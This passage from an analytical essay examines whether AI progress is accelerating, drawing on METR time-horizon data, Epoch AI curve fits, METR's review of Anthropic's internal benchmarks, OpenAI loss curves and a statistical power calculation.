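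The data cannot easily distinguish Hanson's series of exponential growth modes from a hyperbola. Mathematically, a hyperbola is a sum of infinitely many exponentials with different growth rates, so three or four of them can approximate it over a finite period. But the two accounts give very different forecasts. As AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains, growth in the present mode might continue more slowly than a continuous super-exponential law implies, until a new and perhaps much faster mode begins. On Hanson's account, steady growth since the Industrial Revolution is expected and gives little information about when the next mode will start.

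Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential within a phase. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared growth laws for total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Across countries and periods, they found strong evidence that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. The amount itself changes over longer periods, and Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, dated increases in it to around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

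### Nordhaus's tests of the mechanism

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how an approaching singularity driven by information technology would affect the rest of the economy, then looked for those effects instead of fitting one long curve. He argued that the key question is how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, such as labour.

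*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation. Labour is fixed, and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital earns a growing share of income as it becomes more productive, so the same 10% improvement applies to more and more of the economy.

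If capital starts with 30% of income and firms add no new machines, output at first grows by 3% a year. After about 42 years, capital's share reaches 50% and output grows by 5% a year, although innovation has not sped up. Investment in new machines would make this happen sooner.

Nordhaus derived six predictions, which *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises.

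| Indicator | Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | speeds up | slowing |
| Capital's share of income | approaches 100% | rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | falls very fast | falling slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital relative to output | rises | falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | becomes dominant | rising slowly |
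| Wage growth | speeds up | slowing |

Four of Nordhaus's six tests were negative. The other two were positive, but the quantities they measured, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, were rising too slowly to suggest a singularity before 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near and published the final version of the study in 2021.

*Kurzweilomics Revisited*, a later review of related forecasts from the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly found no acceleration in real economic growth. Growth had exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, when a housing bubble was beginning, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Ray Kurzweil acknowledged in 2024 that the productivity figures were a puzzle for his thesis.

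These negative results show that information technology had not replaced enough labour across the whole economy to speed up growth in output and wages. They are much weaker evidence about feedback within AI research. A company's software could become many times more efficient before its customers changed how they work, and until then all six of Nordhaus's indicators might barely move.

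## What tests on public AI benchmarks have found

Evaluators can test a new model within weeks of its release, while wages and output may take years to respond to better AI. But the benchmark records are short. METR's time-horizon data start with GPT-2 in 2019, and Epoch AI's index starts with GPT-3.5 in 2022.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the time horizons of 12 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the data (R² ≥ 0.96), while the line and the hyperbola fit poorly. In May 2026, METR was still citing this comparison as its reason for drawing an exponential trend.

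This null result counts only against hyperbolas that bend clearly away from an exponential. With a large enough exponent, a hyperbola is almost an exponential and would have fit about as well. Kwa and colleagues did not fit a double exponential because they thought a curve with more parameters would probably overfit so few points. The exponential's high R² does not rule out a double exponential. If the horizon's growth rate had risen steadily to three times its starting value, an exponential fitted to noise-free, evenly spaced data would still have had an R² of 0.98.

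An exploratory fit to models from 2024 alone hinted at a speed-up, with a doubling time of about three months compared with seven for the whole period. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on a handful of models. AI would reach a one-month time horizon around mid-2029 if the long trend continued, but in 2027 or even late 2026 if the recent one did. Kwa and colleagues wrote that future work should test formally for a change of slope if growth stayed fast.

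They also did not expect the exponential to hold indefinitely. An AI that could do every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential, regardless of the trend across the first 12 models.

### Epoch AI's eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader test of whether progress had sped up. The test used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on the WeirdML V2 coding benchmark. The mathematics index combines results on several sets of problems, from school competitions to research-level questions, and uses the same kind of statistical model as the ECI.

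Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. For the time horizon, it fitted them to the logarithm, so each curve implies faster growth in hours than its name suggests.

| Curve | What it means for the time horizon in hours |
|---|---|
| One straight line | exponential growth |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | two exponentials with different doubling times |
| One line, with a single change of slope if the data justify it | exponential growth, with at most one change of doubling time |
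| Line with a logarithmic term, *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | super-exponential, with a slowly shrinking doubling time |
| Quadratic, *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | super-exponential |
| Power law, *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | super-exponential |
| Exponential, *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | double exponential |
| Hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | infinite at *t*₀ |

The second and third curves both allow a trend break. The third fits a date at which the slope changed. The second fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning, so a model without reasoning released in 2025 still belongs to the slower line. The two lines need not meet, which allows for a sudden jump in scores as well as a change of pace.

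Epoch AI tested each curve on scores that had not been used to fit it, up to six months ahead. The first forecasts started from January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. For two of them, it averaged the errors both by model and by day, the latter to keep a month with many releases from dominating the result. This gave six comparisons of the eight curves for each measure.

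There was strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics had sped up, compared with a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted best overall. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose about two to three times as fast.

On these three measures, steady growth since 2023 did badly, but the five accelerating curves did not do better than two phases of steady growth. This null result is weak because several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

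The two lines also had an advantage in this comparison, because Epoch AI drew the boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models with hindsight, while any acceleration in the smooth curves had to come from the dates and scores alone. The first widely known reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out only in September 2024. There was nothing to fit the second line to before then, so its forecasting record covers about a year and a half, or three non-overlapping six-month periods.

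### One break or a continuing bend

Steady acceleration is hard to distinguish from a single increase in the growth rate. Epoch AI found that the ECI rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year after. If an index rose at each of these rates for 20 months, a quadratic matching its scores at the start, break and end would never differ from it by more than 1.7 points. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released 14 months apart, are 20 points apart on the ECI.

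| Time after the last score | Gain if the second line continues | Gain if the quadratic continues |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points | 9.6 points |
| 1 year | 14 points | 20.4 points |
| 2 years | 28 points | 45.6 points |

The two forecasts differ by less than 3 points at six months, the horizon Epoch AI used for its main comparison. At two years they differ by almost 18 points, but few of the models needed to show which forecast is more accurate existed when Epoch AI ran the test.

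The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about METR's revised figures, notes that progress on the ECI became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, some months before o1-preview. A fitted break date can easily be off by a few months, so this does not refute the explanation based on reasoning models. Epoch AI treats "reasoning" as an imprecise label because developers made several changes at about the same time. They used more computing power per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning late in training, and had models write out their reasoning. Splitting the data by model type cannot separate the effects of these changes.

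### Where no speed-up appeared

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. This is a null result for all the accelerating curves and for a trend break.

The main reason to discount the WeirdML result is that it includes little early data. The first forecast was for January 2025, after reasoning models had arrived. If progress on WeirdML changed pace in late 2024, most of the forecasts came after the change, when a straight line would predict scores well anyway. Epoch AI's other explanation was that progress on tasks like WeirdML's really was steady, because developers had not trained their models for them.

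The second explanation is a reason to doubt how broadly the three positive results apply. All three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard to improve their models' performance in them. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

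The evidence on such tasks is mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 real-world complications each had, such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. However, even the messier half was fairly tidy, since no task scored above 8 and writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

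METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. It also found that AI systems did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. In some fields, the time horizon is a poor measure. Nguyen and Fithian give the example of video-understanding tasks, where the time a person needs does little to predict whether an AI will succeed.

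METR's November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a gap between kinds of task at one moment, so we can't tell from them whether models are closing it at a constant or a rising pace. Kinniment and colleagues do report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

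### Time horizons without visible reasoning

If written-out reasoning caused the speed-up, growth should be slower when models can't use it. A June 2026 study measured time horizons without visible reasoning and compared three growth curves. An exponential fit best, with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a hyperbola and 0.46 for a straight line. The horizon doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject.

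These doubling times are all longer than the seven months METR found for its own tasks, and more than twice its recent estimates. The comparison suggests, but only weakly, that visible reasoning accounts for much of the recent speed-up, because the two sets of tasks differ.

Linear growth fit the data poorly in this study. The study also found no evidence that a hyperbola fits better than an exponential, though this null result is less decisive than the one Kwa and colleagues reported. The exponential left 13% of the variation unexplained and the hyperbola 18%. Assuming ten independent models, curves with the same number of parameters, and errors measured on the same scale, that difference would amount to 3.3 points on the Bayesian information criterion, or odds of about 5 to 1 for the exponential. Errors shared between models would bring the odds closer to even.

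### Why METR's doubling times keep shrinking

METR's headline estimate of the doubling time was seven months in March 2025. In January 2026, after revising its tasks, it reported about four months for models released since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR changed both the tasks and the range of models between reports, so the decline across these three figures doesn't by itself establish super-exponential growth.

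METR published enough detail in January 2026 to separate the two effects. The table gives its doubling times in days.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On the original tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44%. Changing the tasks cuts it by about a fifth for models since 2023 or 2024, but doesn't reduce it for the full period. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost exactly the estimate the original tasks had already given for models since 2024.

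The left-hand column is evidence that growth sped up, because the starting date would make no systematic difference if growth had been steady since 2019. But a single change of pace would produce the same pattern, so the column isn't evidence that growth keeps speeding up. For example, a time horizon might double every eight months for five years and every four months after that. One exponential fitted to the whole history would give a doubling time of eight months at the switch, 7.4 a year later, 6.7 after two years and 6.1 after three. Fitting only the models released after the switch would give four months.

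The effect of changing the tasks is harder to interpret. For models since 2023, the revised estimate of 131 days is about a fifth lower than the original, just inside the original 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this interval allows for a completely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks in the revised set were old ones, so the change is more significant than its position inside the interval suggests.

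The full-period figure in the right-hand column also combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models, because METR did not retest those three on the revised tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models. On a logarithmic plot, this makes the trend flatter before GPT-4 and steeper afterwards, while the average slope stays the same. METR found that the combined series was slightly less straight than the original. Someone looking for super-exponential growth could attribute this bend to AI progress, but at least part of it comes from the change of tasks.

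Kwa and colleagues had found a stronger version of this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. According to the benchmark's labels, its easiest fixes took around four minutes, but the four that Kwa and colleagues timed typically took people 33 minutes. This error makes weak models look weaker and affects strong ones less, so it exaggerates growth. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon almost eight times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

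Neither the uncertainty in human timings that ErnestScribbler examined nor the flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found can explain the fall from seven months to 3.6 months.

The 80% time horizon gives a different impression of the recent trend. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noted that it barely moved for a while after GPT-4, climbed quickly until o3 in April 2025, and then returned to roughly its earlier slope. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had attracted attention, lay close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One reader said that some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% estimates for recent models. The readers judged the trend by eye from a few points, so their observation hints at a null result but is not a test. If they are right, the speed-up was a temporary surge in what models can do reliably, not a lasting change of pace or super-exponential growth.

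*METR Time Horizons* estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power and could no longer expand so fast. By November 2026, the doubling time in METR's trend was 3.6 months, still about tenfold growth a year, so the trend showed neither the predicted slowdown nor further acceleration.

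The newest horizons fall between the levels expected at the two growth rates, closer to the faster one. Cotra recalls that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours. Ten months later, a seven-month doubling time would have raised it to about 13 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time to about 34. The highest figure for a public model in the November 2026 update was 27 hours. The shortfall from 34 hours does not show that growth slowed during the year, because the new tasks are harder, the leading model may have come out some time before the update, and each estimate has a wide margin of error.

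A direct test for continuing acceleration would keep the tasks fixed and compare periods of equal length after 2024. *METR Time Horizons* has the closest available comparison, with a doubling time of three months for models from 2025 alone and four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together. This suggests acceleration, but the two groups overlap and contain few models, and the doubling time METR reported in November, 3.6 months, is longer than the three months for 2025.

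## Trend breaks in laboratory data and what caused them

Public benchmarks do not settle whether progress kept accelerating after 2024. AI companies have better evidence, because they test models before release and keep measurements they rarely publish. In November 2026, outsiders saw parts of two such records. An internal benchmark index at Anthropic has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before.

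### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and its researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For unreleased models, the day they became available to most employees stands in for a release date, so they fit on the same timeline as the others.

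In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on how the index is scaled, which requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

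The ratio also depends on which models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the team said a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Its judgement drew on more than AECI, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much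 of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

The gap between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubled pace. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of that document, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition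 of dramatic acceleration. An index that is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9 cannot show whether the company was above or below two.

### A jump, a steeper line or a curve

Much of the increase coincides with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He argues that the data from newer internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

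A mixture of the two is harder to exclude. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and found that this matched the scores well with a slope 1.63 times the old one. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model and to train its successor, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper line ten weeks later, which gave 1.69. The redrawn charts come with no statistical comparison, and a jump and a delay both make a fit more flexible. Still, the charts suggest that part of the 1.9 may be a one-time gain.

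A lasting change of slope is not enough to establish super-exponential growth. AECI rises by about 29 points a year on the new trend, which implies about 15 on the old one. Anthropic built its own version of the index, so these points may not be the same size as Epoch AI's. A straight line on such an index means exponential growth in time horizons, so two lines mean one exponential followed by another with about half the doubling time. A better training method could cause one such change without any further acceleration.

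If feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress, the slope should keep rising after October 2025. dprkay points out that a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would be super-exponential growth. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

Such a climb would barely show in the scores. Suppose the slope rose evenly from 23 to 35 points a year over twelve months. AECI would gain 13 points in the first half of the year and 16 in the second, while a constant slope of 29 would give 14.5 in each. The two paths would be 1.5 points apart at mid-year. On METR's chart, some internal models differ by slightly more than that, 1.6 or 1.7 points, from public models with the same date. dprkay takes the models in each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model.

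### The loss curves

OpenAI's series looks more dramatic. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), log-perplexity on the company's test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, where a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

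Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. In their fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. They note that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead. Under those laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the previous one did, so the curve flattens when computing power grows steadily.

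Much of the sevenfold ratio comes from a long pause, though. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the first line falls over the whole period from 2022 to February 2026. After that, it barely changed in OpenAI's main models until GPT-5.3. The first line's rate of 0.022 a year is therefore the average of a steep fall and a plateau, and OpenAI never kept up that pace for long. GPT-4 appeared between three and a half and twelve months after GPT-3.5, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 counts as the first, so loss was then falling by between 0.08 and 0.27 a year. The 2026 pace of 0.156 is within that range.

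Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, lists GPT-4.5 at about the same loss as GPT-5.5, although OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a year or more earlier. GPT-4.5 was larger than the models released around the same time. OpenAI had therefore already reached this loss by making a bigger model, and part of the steep fall in 2026 brought its main models back to that level. An analyst who kept only record-setting models would date the start of the steep fall later than February 2026.

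On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both, so neither company's progress came from later training alone. Their loss levels can't be compared, because loss depends on the test text and how that text is split into tokens. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms, more than extra computing power, have driven the growth in capabilities in recent years.

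### Rival explanations

The most discussed explanation is AI doing AI research, but several others could also produce a break. More than one explanation could be true at once, and the breaks at the two companies may have different causes.

#### Reasoning training at different dates

Epoch AI had traced a speed-up in 2024 to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, which then pulled ahead and set the industry's pace. Anthropic's models show a speed-up of about the same size in Epoch AI's public index, but not until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, whereas a second acceleration caused by AI assistance should have brought the industry to about four times its original pace. The simplest explanation is that large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic a year later than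 OpenAI.

METR's lower ratio of 1.4 fits this account. OpenAI's speed-up falls early in METR's baseline period, so adding OpenAI's models makes the old trend steeper and the new one stand out less. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's assessment favoured a non-AI factor as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

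The dates fit nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the explanation works only if the company expanded reasoning training later. Reasoning training also cannot explain OpenAI's loss figures, because it comes after the stage that loss measures. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

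#### A backlog of pretraining gains

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a cause for OpenAI's break that has little to do with AI assistance. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. The gap was therefore long enough to fix the pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research and then use accumulated computing power. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

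The figures fit this view. If loss had kept falling by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, it would have been about 0.62 by November 2026. OpenAI's post treats the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as not yet reached, so the 2026 models have made up only part of the progress that OpenAI missed during the pause. This baseline favors the backlog explanation, since scaling laws predict that the early pace would have slowed. Still, a backlog alone explains both the plateau and the fall, while AI assistance explains only the fall.

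#### More computing power

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but it is less clear that this rules out a one-time jump at Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might have trained the model with more compute than its usual trend would predict. A leak had described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, the jump might be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace. This suggestion is weakened by Kaplan's post, which says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that Anthropic trained some of its 2026 frontier models with less than 10^26 operations.

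No comparable statement exists for OpenAI, and gw's account includes a surplus of unused computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI only used more compute, but if they lie below it, the company also found better methods.

#### AI doing the research

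METR estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's present speed-up, but this figure is subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. The public evidence for it is mostly indirect. One researcher recalled that coding up an idea once took a day or more, which discouraged some experiments, and said that they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) used the eightfold figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the result.

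Hiring in the same research teams is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, but rapid hiring explains a faster pace only if hiring was slower before.

According to METR's account, non-AI factors mattered a great deal in late 2025 and AI mattered most by October 2026, yet a single straight line fits the scores across the whole period. Either the other factors faded at about the rate that AI took over, or the slope has been rising and the scores are too noisy to show it. nostalgebraist's explanation does not require AI to have taken over from other factors.

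The case for AI-driven pretraining gains at OpenAI rests more on future advances. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has brought to mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If he thinks those advances are still to come, they are unlikely to be the main reason loss fell in 2026.

New data should help, because the explanations lead to different predictions for 2027.

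| Explanation | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training arrived late | rises at its present slope | unaffected |
| Backlog of pretraining gains | largely unaffected | falls more slowly once the backlog runs out |
| Temporary surge in compute | slows when compute returns to trend | slows when compute returns to trend |
| AI does more of the research | steepens further, unless a bottleneck intervenes | steepens further, unless a bottleneck intervenes |

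Broader measures have so far shown no change to match the steep fall in loss. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR noted on 5 December that neither the ECI nor its own capability index breaks trend when OpenAI's loss does.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates a factor of about ten.

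She starts by assuming that capabilities now advance twice as fast and that AI is the reason.

The second step separates algorithms from hardware. Cotra treats capability as "effective compute", meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two factors add. Suppose the growth rate of effective compute doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithmic progress must then have become 3 times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

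Next, she assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments. She uses a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. If compute continues on its earlier trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9.

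The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, hiring and additional computing power offset this difficulty enough to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the human workforce grows no faster. AI's contribution then has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. To account for several months of this, Cotra raises her estimate to about 10.

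The result means researchers work as if they had ten days for each calendar day, which is more useful than having ten times as many people. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. The next table repeats her second and third steps for the range that METR considered unsurprising, without the adjustment for harder ideas and on the assumption that algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of earlier growth.

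| Overall pace due to AI | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.8 times (AI causes 80% of a doubling) | 2.2 to 2.6 times | 4.8 to 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The other assumptions matter about as much. Kaplan's remark that algorithms have dominated recent progress suggests that less labour would be needed. If algorithms supplied 80% of earlier growth, doubling the pace would take only about five times the labour. Labour and compute are weighted equally for convenience, and the answer is very sensitive to that choice. A two- to threefold gain in algorithmic progress needs 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour if labour has a weight of 0.7, and 10 to 39 times if it has a weight of 0.3.

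Cotra finds some support in an informal Slack poll, in which Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Only months earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

If Cotra is right about the fourth step, a straight line after October 2025 requires AI to contribute more and more labour. Finding no further steepening would therefore show that the feedback was too weak to outpace the growing difficulty of research, but not that AI's contribution had stopped growing.

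### How forecasters responded

Cotra expects AI's contribution to keep growing as models improve, and by naively extrapolating that growth she arrives at superintelligence within a year. She wrote that METR's findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of that scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

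*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project updated its forecast in November and still expects a singularity fairly soon. Davidson is less bullish than the group appears to be. He divides the feedback loop into three links: a higher index score yields more research labour, more labour yields more total research effort, and more effort raises the score again. METR's findings made him think the first link is much stronger than he had believed. They changed his view of the second only slightly, because a doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme shortage of compute but not against one that caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

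Davidson also sees evidence for feedback in explanations where AI contributed little. If AI did not supply the extra labour, and hiring and experiment compute did not speed up, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would strengthen the third link. His argument is weaker if the cause was a single new method such as reasoning training, which can raise the return on research for a while without making the next discovery easier.

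Naam, who thinks the popular forecasts are badly wrong, relies on data from inside other companies. He extrapolated METR's trend from ECI scores and got a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September. For real research work inside the companies, OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so his figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. A gap in level, however large, is not evidence about acceleration, because both horizons could be growing at the same rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. This is more relevant, though it covers four months at a company other than the one METR assessed.

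## How much acceleration or slowing a short series can hide

Most public tests for acceleration cover only a few years of AI progress. An analyst can work out in advance how large an acceleration such a test would probably miss. That size depends on the number of models, the length of the period and the scatter of the scores around their trend.

### A worked power calculation

Take the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, counted in doublings. The simplest curve that allows for acceleration is the quadratic:

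y = a + bt + ct²

Here *y* is the number of doublings since some starting level and *t* is the time in years. The growth rate is *b* + 2*ct* doublings a year, so it rises by 2*c* each year, or falls if *c* is negative.

Because of noise, the fitted *c* differs from the true one, and its standard error is the typical size of that difference. For *n* models spaced evenly over *T* years, each scattered around the curve by about σ (sigma) doublings, the standard error is roughly

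SE(c) = √(180σ²/(nT⁴))

The *T*⁴ appears because curvature is easier to detect over a longer period. When the period doubles, a curve with the same *c* deviates four times as far from the nearest straight line.

Suppose an analyst has 15 models from three years, with a scatter of half a doubling. The standard error of *c* is then 0.19. The usual test, at the 5% significance level, rejects steady growth if the fitted *c* is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero (here, 0.38 in either direction). For an 80% chance of rejecting steady growth, the true *c* has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.54.

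An average doubling time of 3.6 months, the latest figure from Kinniment and colleagues, is equivalent to 3.3 doublings a year. With a *c* of 0.54, growth rises from 1.7 doublings a year at the start of the period to 5.0 at the end, so the doubling time falls from 7.0 months to 2.4. The test would still miss this acceleration one time in five. The next table gives other cases with the same average.

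| Doubling time at start and end (months) | *c* | Chance that the test rejects steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 and 3.6 | 0 | 5% (false alarm) |
| 4.5 and 3.0 | 0.22 | 21% |
| 5.4 and 2.7 | 0.37 | 49% |
| 7.0 and 2.4 | 0.54 | 80% |
| 9.6 and 2.2 | 0.69 | 95% |

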